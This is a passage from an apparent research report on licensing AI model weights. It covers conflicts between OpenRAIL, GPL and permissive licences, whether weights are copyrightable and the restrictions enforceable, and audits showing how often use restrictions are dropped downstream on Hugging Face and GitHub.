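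*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes a method the Japanese company Sakana AI developed to search automatically for good ways to merge models. Sakana used it to make a Japanese-language model, EvoLLM-JP, whose parents included WizardMath-7B-V1.1. Microsoft had released WizardMath for non-commercial research only, so Sakana put the whole merged model under a non-commercial, research-only licence. Sakana then repeated the search using only parents under licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, and released the result, EvoLLM-JP-A, under Apache 2.0. The second model scored 52.4 on a Japanese set of maths problems, and the paper describes its performance as similar to the first model's.

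In this case the restricted parent forced the developers to run a second search, but they lost little quality because good permissive alternatives existed. Such alternatives may not exist for a parent with an unusual skill. The example concerns a non-commercial term, not a behavioural ban, but the outbound licence is worked out the same way for both, since the merged model takes on the limits of every parent.

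Distributing a merge of an OpenRAIL model and a copyleft model puts their licences in conflict, at least on paper. Some publishers release weights under the GPL, and the Free Software Foundation accepts the GPL for data that is not software, provided that it is clear what counts as the source code. If the GPL covers one parent's weights, a distributor must offer the merged model under the GPL with no further restrictions, but the OpenRAIL licence requires its use restrictions to be passed on, so no licence for the merged model can satisfy both. The developer may still merge the models and use the result privately, since neither licence forbids that.

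It is unclear how the GPL applies to model weights. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes. For a model, that could mean the weights, which developers fine-tune directly, or the training data and scripts. If it means the data and scripts, many publishers of "GPL" weights do not comply with their own licence. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), which reconstructs missing information about models' ancestry and licences, applies software rules to chains of models but says it is unsettled how those rules legally apply to models. It also notes that some publishers write only "gpl" with no version number. Someone merging such a model with an Apache 2.0 model needs the number, because only version 3 of the GPL is compatible with Apache 2.0.

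If a system runs several models without merging them, the weights stay in separate files and each file keeps its own licence. For example, a program might send maths questions to one model and translation to another.

### Models trained on another model's outputs

The GPL places almost no restrictions on a program's output. According to the Free Software Foundation, copyright gives a program's author no control over what people produce with it, unless the program copies part of itself into the result. A company can write a proprietary program in a GPL-licensed text editor, and by the same reasoning it could train a closed model on text generated by a GPL-licensed model.

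OpenRAIL-M covers more models because it counts distilled models as derivatives. A developer who distils an OpenRAIL model into a smaller chatbot and publishes it under MIT has dropped the use restrictions, just as if she had published a fine-tuned version under MIT. If she publishes it under the GPL, she cannot meet the terms of both licences, because OpenRAIL-M requires her to pass on the restrictions and the GPL does not allow them.

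The software analogy is less secure for a model trained to imitate another than for fine-tunes and merges, because the new model contains none of the original's weights and its developer may never have accepted the original's licence. If the licence does bind the developer, the restrictions accumulate as they do in a merge. A model trained to imitate both an OpenRAIL model and Llama 4 would be subject to the OpenRAIL bans and would need a name beginning with "Llama". Using an output for something other than training, such as illustrating a GPL program's manual, does not make the program a derivative model. OpenRAIL-M's rule that nobody may use an output in breach of the licence would still apply to the illustration.

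### Apache models in restricted releases

Developers can easily include permissively licensed work in releases with use restrictions. For example, a developer can fine-tune an Apache 2.0 model on medical records and publish the result under an OpenRAIL licence, because Apache allows different terms for modifications and for a derivative work as a whole, as long as she meets its conditions on notices. She can also include Apache or MIT code in the release on similar conditions.

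A developer who modifies an Apache-licensed model and releases the result under an OpenRAIL licence restricts the use of her version only. Anyone can still use the original Apache model for any purpose, even if she re-uploads the unmodified file with an OpenRAIL label. The Apache project cannot include her improvements unless she agrees to relicense them. Similarly, MIT code can be included in a GPL program but GPL code cannot be moved into an MIT project, although the GPL program, unlike her model, remains free software. If the original model were under the GPL, she could not add the use restrictions, because the GPL does not allow them.

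### Source code under a RAIL licence

Most combinations of code and models avoid conflict because the use restrictions apply to the model and not the code. Putting use restrictions on the code itself removes that separation. The RAIL Initiative's online licence generator makes this easy by letting users choose to license source code or an application. McDuff and colleagues report that existing behavioural-use clauses apply mostly to models, but some apply to code and applications.

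Easy Diffusion, a program for running Stable Diffusion on a home computer, uses a custom licence (cmdr2, 2022, *License*). The licence opens with the usual MIT grant, including permission to deal in the software "without restriction", but then makes the grant conditional on compliance with eleven use restrictions. These follow the bans in Stable Diffusion's own licence, including those on medical advice and on use in law enforcement.

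Stable Diffusion's OpenRAIL-M licence did not require the program's developers to restrict their code, because its bans do not cover code. If they had left the code under plain MIT, someone could have replaced Stable Diffusion with an Apache 2.0 model, and the restrictions would no longer have applied. Under the actual licence, a hospital that did so still could not use the program for medical advice. As with the JSON licence, an MIT project can include the code, but a GPL project cannot distribute a program that contains it.

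ccBitTorrent's *License* is more confused. The file-sharing program's documentation describes a "dual-license arrangement" of GPLv2 and a RAIL licence covering the application, the model and the source code. Under an ordinary dual licence, recipients choose whichever licence suits them. ccBitTorrent's developers state that both apply simultaneously and that users must obey all the terms of each.

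Nobody can do that and share the program. Their RAIL licence, which they generated in October 2025, bans military use, disinformation and many other activities. Because it is a RAIL and not an OpenRAIL, it can restrict more than particular uses. It states that "You may not distribute the Artifact to any third parties" and also forbids derivatives, while GPLv2 permits both. The documentation's list of restrictions notes that the RAIL licence does not permit distribution, "unlike GPL-2.0", but does not resolve the difference.

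If ccBitTorrent's developers wrote all the code, they have not infringed anything, but their recipients are in the same position as people who received programs under "GPL, but military use is prohibited". GPLv2 allows them to give a copy to a friend, but doing so breaches the RAIL licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy calls this the self-contradictory licence problem. If the developers included anybody else's GPL code, they are in breach too. Switching to an OpenRAIL licence would restore the right to distribute and modify the program, but the remaining bans would still contradict the GPL. The developers could fix the conflict by using only one licence or by letting recipients choose between the two, although recipients could then avoid the bans by choosing the GPL.

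### An image program, release by release

Software can realistically combine material under several licences. *Copyright issues with training and using AI models* (Kaede, 2025), a set of slides for OSADL members, depicts object-detection software that uses models under MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenRAIL-M, with GPL-3.0 also among the licences.

Suppose a developer writes a program that generates botanical illustrations. Her own code is under MIT. The program calls a GPLv3 library that sharpens images, and it loads an image model under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M. She has also fine-tuned that model on old plant drawings. What each release needs depends on which of these parts it contains:

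| Release | Terms | What she includes |
|---|---|---|
| Her source files alone | MIT | The MIT text, a note that the program needs a GPLv3 library, and a link to the model's licence |
| The built program with the library, but no weights | GPLv3 for the whole | The GPLv3 text, the source code of the whole program, the library's notices and her MIT notice |
| An installer with the weights in a separate folder | GPLv3 for the program, OpenRAIL-M for the weights | Everything for the built program, plus a copy of OpenRAIL-M, the model's notices and an agreement imposing the bans on use of the model only |
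| The fine-tuned weights alone | OpenRAIL-M, or other terms that include its bans | A copy of OpenRAIL-M, the original notices, a statement of which files she changed, and the bans |
| A website where people use the fine-tuned model | Her terms of service, including the bans | A notice of the bans and a copy of OpenRAIL-M |

Her source files can stay under MIT, but once she ships the program with the library, the combined program is under GPLv3, and recipients may use it for any purpose. The GPL does not cover her fine-tuned weights, because they contain none of the library's code and running a GPL tool during training does not extend the licence to the result.

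GPLv3 does not require her to publish the program's source when she runs it on the website. The AGPL would have, if it had covered the library and she had modified the library. OpenRAIL-M, however, does apply to hosting.

She should not compile the weights into a single executable with the program. That would make it hard to argue that they are an aggregate, and the GPLv3 library would then require her to offer the weights without the bans. Having her MIT code between the library and the weights would not help. The foundation rejects the same idea for proprietary code, saying that a permissively licensed "wrapper" does not change the fact that the GPL part is included in the whole.

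If she needs a single file, the easiest solution is probably to replace the sharpening library with a permissively licensed one. Her code and the weights could then go in one executable without a licence conflict, although she would have to tell recipients that the bans apply to the model inside it. She could also ask the library's copyright holders for an exception.

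## Whether the restrictions bind, and why that matters for compatibility

Every conflict described so far assumes that the licence on the weights has legal force. Copyright protects program code, but it is doubtful that it protects weights, because nobody writes a model's billions of numbers. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue that most use restrictions on AI models are probably unenforceable in the United States. They reason that copyright probably does not protect weights or outputs, so developers have no copyright to license and must rely on contract. Contracts bind only those who agreed to them, and federal copyright law may override some of them.

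### Is there copyright in weights?

A developer chooses the data, the model's design and the training method. An automatic process then adjusts the model's numerical weights until it predicts well, and the developer does not pick any particular weight. Henderson and Lemley compare this with the US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on AI-generated text and images. The Office likens a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, so the prompter is not the author of the result. They argue that training choices are at least as remote from the weights as a prompt is from its output. They also point out that American copyright excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns an input into an output.

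One objection is that courts protect object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer executes, although programmers do not write it by hand either. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler produces object code from source code that a person wrote. Weights have no human-written original.

A developer might instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data, since copyright can cover a creative selection of material. But most developers filter bulk copies of the web automatically, which involves little creative selection. Even a developer with a small, hand-picked dataset would have to show that the model is substantially similar to the dataset, and it rarely is. Copyright probably does cover the code that runs the model, but users can usually run the weights with other software.

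*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* finds no settled American precedent on whether copyright protects model weights, and considers protection unlikely. In the closest appeals ruling, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that an author must be human. Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge* contrasts that ruling with *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an AI-generated image that the Copyright Office registered after the applicant showed control over where each piece was placed. Few developers could show that kind of control over billions of weights.

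European courts have ruled on a different question, whether weights contain copies of the works used in training. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided that they can, in a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. Prompts had made the model reproduce song lyrics, which the court took as proof that the model contained them. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) records that the London court had no evidence of a memorised copy, though The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as a direct contradiction. The London case was under appeal in February 2026.

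Neither court had to decide whether the developer owns a copyright in its own weights, because a file can contain other people's lyrics even if the file itself has no author. The two issues are easy to confuse in American law because the Copyright Act uses "copy" in its rules on both protection and infringement. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the Act does not specify whether weights are a copy.

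EU law also has a right that protects investment in databases, but it probably doesn't help model developers either. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing data, that the right does not cover investment in creating data, and training creates the weights.

### Conditions and promises

Even if a court found copyright in weights, a use restriction might not be enforceable through copyright. American law distinguishes a licence condition from a promise, or covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes copyright. The owner can sue that person whether or not they agreed to the licence. Breaking a promise is only a breach of contract, and the owner can sue only someone who made the promise.

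Two appeals rulings show how courts distinguish conditions from promises. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the court treated the terms of an open-source licence for model-railway software as conditions. They required anyone who distributed the code to keep the attributions and describe their changes. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the terms of the game *World of Warcraft* banned bots that play for the user. The court held that this ban was a promise, because using a bot did not violate any of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. Otherwise, it reasoned, software companies could turn any conduct they disliked into infringement by making their licences conditional on avoiding it.

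OpenRAIL-M contains both kinds of term. Its flow-down duty applies when someone distributes the model, much like the attribution duty in *Jacobsen*. Its ban on harassment looks more like the ban on bots, even though the drafters made the permissions conditional on obeying it. An American court could therefore find that a distributor who removes the bans infringes copyright, while a user who harasses people with the model only breaches a contract.

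### What contract can do

A permissive or copyleft licence works without anyone agreeing to it, because it grants a permission that people would otherwise lack. If copyright doesn't protect a model, a ban on certain uses binds only people who have agreed to it. American courts generally enforce terms that users must click to accept, but are sceptical of terms behind a link that users may never notice. Henderson and Lemley report that the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion require a click, but that people regularly upload the same models elsewhere with the terms changed or missing. People who download those copies have probably not agreed to any terms.

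Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and adds restrictions in a separate usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that the model cards never mention this policy. Even a user who read it could still argue that Apache 2.0 already permits the restricted use.

Even a valid agreement may be unenforceable because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract is governed by state law, and the Copyright Act expressly overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. The federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract can create such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one of them enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of uncopyrightable material because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. In 2022 the appeals court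 in New York took the opposite view. It would not let Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics that Genius does not own, use its terms of service to stop Google copying the transcriptions. A California judge went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), holding that X's terms against scraping public posts would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress enacted.

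Courts have also applied pre-emption to disputes over AI training. Sookman (2025) describes a ruling in Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI confirming that federal copyright law displaces claims for unjust enrichment over training. The ruling is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a model licence, because it concerned a publisher's claim against a developer that did not rest on a contract.

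Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least likely to enforce terms that protect the developer's market, such as bans on training a competing model. They put naming rules like Meta's in the same group, because these restrict copies and derivatives. Bans on impersonation or malicious code are more likely to be enforced, since they protect privacy and public safety and have little to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley concede that courts may enforce such bans for policy reasons, which is the strongest objection to their own argument. Enforcement would still reach only users who agreed to the terms.

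If copyright protects model weights, the flow-down duty is the part of OpenRAIL-M most likely to count as a copyright condition. If it does not, the duty is more likely to be pre-empted than the use bans it passes on, because it controls how people distribute the model.

European developers may have more scope to enforce use restrictions through contract. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the EU's database directive does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. If national courts took the same approach to model weights, the restrictions could be enforceable even without copyright in the weights, but only against users who had agreed to them.

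### Who could sue over a derivative model

Mitchell poses the problem with an example. BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the company's version to harass a person online. The possible claims under the licence are roughly these:

| Who sues whom | Copyright, if weights have it | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience sues the harasser | Possible, because the new version contains BigScience's weights, if the ban is a condition | Only if he accepted BigScience's terms, or a court lets BigScience enforce the company's |
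| The company sues the harasser | Possible for its own changes, if the ban is a condition | Yes, if he accepted terms that contain the ban |
| The victim sues the harasser | No, because she owns no rights in the model | Only if a court treats her as an intended beneficiary of the terms |
| BigScience sues the company | Strong if the company removed the bans, unclear if it kept them but never enforced them | The same, if the company accepted the licence |

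Mitchell says he does not know the answer to most of these questions. For the harassment victim, he points to the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy bought televisions containing GPL software and argues that a buyer may enforce the duty to supply source code, although it wrote none of that software. The victim has a harder case, because she never received the model and OpenRAIL-M does not name people like her as beneficiaries. She may not need the licence, since laws against harassment and defamation protect her whichever tool the harasser used.

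### Enforcement so far

No developer is known to have sued anyone for breaking a use restriction on downloadable weights. Henderson and Lemley found no such lawsuit in their 2025 article, despite what they call perfect test cases. Stable Diffusion's licence, for example, contains terms that would prohibit sexual images of people who have not consented, and users have made many such images with the model. In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make these images. That case relied on California's law against unfair competition, which applies regardless of any model's licence.

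The cost of suing can hardly be the whole explanation, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley suggest that AI companies may not want to win. They train on material scraped from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable could be used against them.

Meta has tried to control copies of its models without suing. In March 2023 it began sending takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to unofficial repositories that hosted its first Llama model. It gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests, so no court decided whether Meta held a copyright in the model.

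Hosting sites can act on a licence without going to court. Hugging Face's content policy allows it to restrict material that violates an applicable licence. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face removed a model in 2023 that made a synthetic voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Its staff cited the licence for the voice-conversion project the model was built on. Section 4 of that licence prohibits using the project for "religious and political activities". Hugging Face at first redacted the published takedown request. After journalists reported the case, it revealed more of the request and said that the rightsholder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether there was official pressure behind the request.

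The Chinese authorities had made similar demands of GitHub in 2021, based on Chinese law, and many of the repositories stayed available in Europe. The licence gave Hugging Face a reason to remove the model that did not depend on any country's law, although the model could also have produced legitimate satire.

Gorwa and Veale doubt that licences are a good basis for moderation. A platform that hosts models has to interpret many sets of often vague terms, and can usually detect a breach only when someone uploads a model that violates them. Hugging Face has also moderated without relying on a licence. In 2022 it blocked GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, after its staff failed to find any licence or access control that would limit the model to research.

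### What this changes for compatibility

If there is no copyright in weights, the GPL does not apply to them. Its conditions bind people who need copyright permission to copy or change a work, and GPLv3 defines the program it covers as a "copyrightable work". A developer can then merge an OpenRAIL model with a GPL model, a combination for which no outbound licence could otherwise satisfy both licences. She can distribute the merged model with BigScience's thirteen bans attached, without permission from the publisher of the GPL weights.

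Whether a developer who merges two models must attach the use restrictions to the result depends on whether she agreed to OpenRAIL-M and whether the duty to pass the restrictions on survives pre-emption. If she clicked to accept the licence, she may owe BigScience that duty under contract. If she took both models from re-uploads without agreeing to anything, she could probably publish the merged model under MIT. Someone who only receives the merged model from her owes the original publishers only what he has agreed to.

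Copyleft may therefore be weaker than use restrictions on model weights, because the GPL relies on copyright, while OpenRAIL-M also works through agreement. A publisher could still require downloaders to accept the GPL as a contract. A developer who had accepted both licences as contracts could not distribute a merged model without breaking at least one of them.

Programs are different because the GPL code in them is still protected by copyright. If the developer of the botanical program compiled OpenRAIL weights into it alongside the GPLv3 library, she would breach the GPL by making users accept OpenRAIL's use bans, even if only by contract. She could avoid the breach by leaving the bans out, provided she had never agreed to include them.

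The Munich ruling could also make the GPL relevant again where a code-writing model has memorised GPL functions. If a court treated the model's weights as containing copies of those functions, anyone distributing the model would need permission from the programmers who wrote them, and bans on the model's use might then contradict the GPL. This would extend the ruling well beyond the song lyrics it concerned.

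Distributors may continue to judge licences by their text without waiting for courts, as Debian and Fedora did with the JSON licence. Company lawyers also have reason to be cautious. A firm that ignored the bans on the grounds that weights have no copyright would risk becoming the test case, and the result could depend on which American court heard it. For most firms, following the bans or choosing an Apache-licensed model is cheaper than risking a lawsuit.

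## How often the restrictions survive downstream

OpenRAIL licences rely on each distributor to pass the use restrictions on to the next recipient. Since 2025 several research teams have tried to measure how often this happens by comparing the licence labels of models on Hugging Face with those of the models and programs built from them. They found that restricted licences almost never reappear on the programs and sometimes disappear from fine-tuned copies. A missing label on a program is weak evidence of a breach, because the programs in these audits generally load a model by name and do not contain it. It is better evidence on a fine-tuned copy, because whoever publishes the copy is distributing the model.

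### Programs that use restricted models

In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues started with records of about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned these models by name. Because a name may appear only in a comment, they kept a file only if its code passed the name to a known command for loading or running a model. That left 136,375 repositories using 6,999 models. They ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on the licence and notice files in each repository.

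They sorted the licences into categories, one of which, "ML License", corresponds to restricted model licences. Only 0.4% of the links from restricted models led to a program with a licence in the same category. They also checked each link against OSADL's compatibility matrix, to which they had added rules for AI licences. Of the 362,424 links that they could judge, they flagged 128,568, or 35.5%, as violations:

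| Model's licence | Program's licence | Flagged links | Share of all links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model licence | Permissive | 109,214 | 30.1% |
| Non-commercial | Permissive | 8,980 | 2.5% |
| Non-commercial, share-alike | Permissive | 3,338 | 0.9% |
| Permissive | Public domain | 2,117 | 0.6% |
| Copyleft | Permissive | 1,702 | 0.5% |
| Other combinations | Various | 3,217 | 0.9% |

Restricted models in permissively licensed programs account for 84.9% of the flagged links. Without them, the violation rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues also got low rates when they applied two older licence matrices to the same kind of link. The matrix behind the European Commission's licence tool gave 3.2%, and one from an earlier study of models on GitHub gave 1.1%. They attribute the gap to the older matrices' lack of rules for AI licences. That criticism is fair, but it also means that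 most of the 35.5% violation rate depends on their rule that a program must include the terms of any model it uses. If the rule does not apply to programs that only name a model, most of the flagged links are not violations.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, followed licences along longer chains, from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a program that uses the model. Of the 232,270 chains they traced, 62.3% had at least one part with no declared licence, so they measured survival on the other 87,639. Restricted licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to program, and in 77.9% of the steps the program had a permissive licence instead. They call this kind of replacement "license laundering". For example, 321 programs with a known licence used StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, and 314 of them did not carry a restricted licence.

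The 0.4% and 4.2% figures differ tenfold partly because the two audits counted different things. The 2025 audit covered popular models of every kind, while the 2026 audit covered only models whose publishers list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. The 2026 audit also counted each chain from dataset to model to program, so a program that uses a model trained on 21 datasets can count up to 21 times. Neither figure measures the share of developers who comply with a licence.

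### What an MIT label on a program covers

An MIT licence file in a GitHub repository ordinarily covers the code in that repository. The audits found programs by searching for commands that load a model by name, and these commands usually download the weights from Hugging Face when the program runs. The weights are usually too large to store in the repository itself. StarCoder's 15.5 billion parameters take up about 31 gigabytes at two bytes each, and GitHub refuses ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes.

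Releasing a program under the MIT licence does not put the StarCoder model it loads under that licence. Jewitt and colleagues write that for the 314 programs "no record of those prohibitions survives", which is true of the repositories. But the prohibitions still apply to the model, which the program downloads from Hugging Face.

The survival rates also depend heavily on which licences programmers prefer for their code. In the 2025 audit, permissive licences made up 90.6% of the licences that ScanCode found in repositories, copyleft licences 6.3% and restricted model licences 0.2%. A permissive model will therefore usually end up in a permissive program even if the developer never looked at the model's licence. The 2026 audit's survival rate of 95.1% for permissive licences, from dataset to program, partly reflects this preference. Copyleft licences survived 39.0% of the steps from model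 to program, which Jewitt and colleagues attribute to the long experience that programmers and their tools have with copyleft. But a developer who chose the GPL for her own reasons and happened to load a GPL model would also raise that figure.

A program's licence does not show how the model it uses is licensed. In a preliminary result from the 2025 audit, 81.5% of the repositories that call a company's proprietary AI service over the internet also have permissive licences. An MIT licence on a script that sends questions to a commercial chatbot does not put the chatbot under MIT. The script's author may have broken the company's terms of service, but the licence on her code is no evidence of that.

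The audits show that very few repositories include a copy of the model's terms. The 2026 audit let a repository have several licence categories at once, so a program with its own code under MIT and a copy of OpenRAIL-M for the model could have counted as keeping the restriction, but hardly any did. Someone who installs one of these programs may use the model for months without learning that its licence forbids medical advice. Jewitt and colleagues give a similar example. The program ai-gradio can load SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model licensed only for non-commercial use, but the program's repository declares no licence and contains no warning to businesses about the model's terms.

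If OpenRAIL-M is read broadly, so that it covers programs that only name a model, many of the flagged links would be breaches. The audits cannot show whether this reading is right, and their figures do not make it more likely.

Audits of GitHub repositories can also miss breaches and flag companies that comply. A company that hosts an OpenRAIL model breaches the licence if it leaves the use restrictions out of its customer terms, but its repository may not show this. If the company includes the restrictions and publishes its code under MIT, it complies, but an audit may still flag it.

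In 86.4% of the flagged links between models and programs, Jewitt and colleagues' prototype tool found at least one licence for the program that would resolve the conflict. This is strong evidence that most of these licence combinations are not contradictory, since no new licence could resolve a contradiction. But changing the program's licence may be the wrong solution. If the tool recommended an OpenRAIL licence to the developer of an MIT program and she adopted it, she would needlessly restrict her own code, as Easy Diffusion's developers did. A short notice about the model's licence would be enough.

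### Conflicts without use restrictions

Wang and colleagues found conflicts in 52% of the chains they studied, a higher rate than in the 2025 audit, but most of the conflicts are unrelated to use restrictions. They built 68,778 chains from 708 datasets, 3,988 models and 12,180 GitHub repositories with at least five stars, and flagged a chain if any neighbouring pair in it failed their permissiveness test.

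At least 82.5% of the conflicts between programs and models involve only MIT, Apache 2.0 and missing licences. The most common, at 23.5%, is a program without a licence that uses an Apache model. This presumably counts as a conflict because a program with no licence does not impose Apache's duties on anyone. The missing licence is inconvenient for people who want to copy the program, but it does not harm the model's publisher. MIT programs that use Apache models make up another 15.1%, and Apache programs that use MIT models make up 7.9%. Developers routinely combine these two licences and need only keep the notices for both.

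Some of the missing licences are a real problem, because nobody has permission to copy a model that has no licence, however the program using it is labelled. This is a different problem from a use restriction such as a ban on harassment. Only one of the ten most common conflicts between programs and models involves a restricted model licence. In that conflict, which accounts for 0.9% of conflicts, a program without a licence uses a model under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, Stable Diffusion's licence.

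Wang and colleagues took their rules for unmentioned terms from LiDetector, a tool for ordinary software licences. They report that LiDetector's developers found incompatibilities in 72.91% of 1,846 GitHub projects. Since the method flags that many ordinary projects, the 52% does not show that software built on AI models has an unusual licensing problem.

Wang and colleagues' reports to developers are more informative about restricted models, though the sample is small. Developers confirmed 11 of the 60 reports, denied 9 and had not answered 40. Those who confirmed a report agreed that something in their licensing needed attention. The confirmed cases included the five MIT projects with OpenRAIL models and one MIT project that used Llama 2, whose developers had not yet changed anything. These figures cannot be used to estimate the share of programs in breach, because Wang and colleagues picked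 popular, active projects with easily corrected conflicts.

### Fine-tuned copies with a different licence

Licence labels are better evidence of whether restrictions survive when the new work is itself a model. Someone who fine-tunes Llama and uploads the result is distributing a modified version of Meta's weights, with no separate program that the new label could describe instead.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face from the parent models that publishers declare. The licence changed in 14.98% of the 320,065 pairs of parent and derived model, or about 48,000 pairs. They then ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from an earlier licence to a later one, and 84% did. Gemma's licence comes first, followed by those of Llama 3.1 and Llama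 3.2 and two OpenRAIL licences. MIT is ninth and Apache 2.0 thirteenth. When a model derived from Gemma had a new licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned copy of one of those Gemma models with only an MIT licence breaches Google's requirement to pass on its use restrictions, and cannot defend this by arguing that the MIT licence covers only their own code.

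However, Laufer and colleagues do not report what share of Gemma or Llama derivatives lost their terms. The 14.98% covers every kind of change, including harmless ones such as releasing a fine-tuned MIT model under Apache 2.0 with the MIT notice kept. Some changes add restrictions. The general label "openrail" comes after Apache 2.0 in the ordering, which suggests that models move from Apache 2.0 to that label more often than the reverse, and Apache 2.0 allows this. The data also has only one licence label per model, so a careful publisher might put her own adjustments under MIT and attach Google's terms for the rest, and the data could show only "MIT".

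*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* examines licence changes between models in a collection of 317,133 language models. It follows each family line from the original model to its last descendant and records the sequence of licences, counting a run of identical licences once. Among models with declared licences, 87 of the 250 distinct sequences (34.8%) contained at least one incompatible step. Moves from Llama or Gemma licences to ordinary ones made up 19.3% of the recorded incompatibilities, and moves from a RAIL to another kind of licence made up 5.3%. Replacing a non-commercial licence with one that allows commercial use accounted for 44.7%.

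The 34.8% is a share of licence sequences, not of models, so it is a poor measure of how common the problem is. Family lines that stayed under Apache 2.0 throughout make up 59% of all lines but count as one sequence out of 250, the same as a sequence that only a few models follow. The list of incompatibilities also includes changes from a permissive licence to strong copyleft, which the paper describes as compatible, and changes involving labels too vague to judge.

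The same data suggest that many publishers keep Meta's terms. Lines that stayed under the Llama 2 licence throughout made up 1.43% of the total. No sequence that moved from Llama 2 to another licence was among the fifteen most common, the last of which made up 0.27%. Many rare sequences could add up to more than that, and the comparison leaves out models with no declared licence, which are about 60% of the collection. Someone who uploads a fine-tuned Llama model and leaves the licence field empty may also have failed to pass on Meta's terms.

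Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement, but carelessness would produce much the same pattern. They found that a derived model's documentation is about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have pages containing phrases such as "automatically generated". A publisher who never edits the page her training software writes may drop the bans without having read them.

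### Whether developers avoid restricted models

Debian refused software under the JSON licence because of its use restriction, but most developers of permissively licensed projects on GitHub evidently did not refuse models with such restrictions. In the 2025 audit by Jewitt and colleagues, at least 30% of the links they could judge ran from a restricted model, and nearly all of those led to permissively licensed programs.

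Some developers may still avoid restricted models. The audits sample programs that use a model, so a developer who read the Llama licence and chose an Apache-licensed model would appear only as a user of the Apache-licensed model. The samples also include many small personal projects, whose developers have less reason to read licences than a company's lawyers or the maintainers of a Linux distribution do. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* collected 167,959 repositories that actually used a Hugging Face model, and about 60% of them had no stars.

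The same paper provides the best evidence that developers are not singling out the use restrictions, because it found that the modest conditions of MIT, Apache 2.0 and the three-clause BSD licence often go unmet too. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, only 4.2% came with the full licence text. Among 462 models and datasets from fifteen of the best-known organisations on Hugging Face, seven had both the text and a copyright notice. The programs did much better with their own licences, and 91.9% included the full text. But when a program used one of the few models that had both the text and a notice, it reproduced the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%).

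Developers keep MIT notices about as rarely as restricted licences survive in the 2026 audit, although the two figures measure different things. An MIT notice is easy to keep and does not restrict use, so dislike of use restrictions cannot explain why developers leave it out. A simpler explanation is that most developers do not see a model's licence as something they need to record. Many of them may be right that they have no duty to, since a program that only names an MIT model does not distribute it.

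Developers seldom discuss whether a model's licence is compatible with their project's, though some people do ask what a model's licence allows. Wang and colleagues read 337 GitHub discussions about licences in projects that use language models, and six dealt with compatibility between the two licences. On the models' own pages, 21.1% of licence discussions were requests to explain the terms, such as whether the licence allowed commercial use.

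The figures mostly support the view that the licences are incompatible in the sense that users lose a freedom. The MIT licence allows people to use a program for any purpose, but anyone who runs that program with StarCoder has to obey StarCoder's use restrictions. Developers could explain this in one sentence, but few have done so.

The audits contain almost no evidence of outright contradictions between licences. Given the share of copyleft programs in the 2025 sample, several thousand of them probably used restricted models. This combination is not among the ten most common violations, even though the tenth had only 60 links, so the matrix either allowed it or could not classify it. Allowing it would be reasonable for GPL programs that load interchangeable weights from a separate file. None of the audits measured how often people create a real contradiction, for example by merging an OpenRAIL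 model with a GPL one.

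## What developers lose and gain

Most programmers who build on restricted models never mention the restrictions, but some companies and projects read a licence before they choose a model. Suppose a university group has trained a translation model, and a company wants to use it in software for hospitals. The group can publish the weights under Apache 2.0 or under BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, which bans thirteen uses. Either way, the company can release its own code under any licence, because its program can load the weights from a separate file. The group has to decide whether the bans will do enough good to make up for the users they put off. If it chooses OpenRAIL-M, the company has to decide whether the model is worth the work of interpreting the bans and imposing them on the hospitals.

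### How many models carry use restrictions

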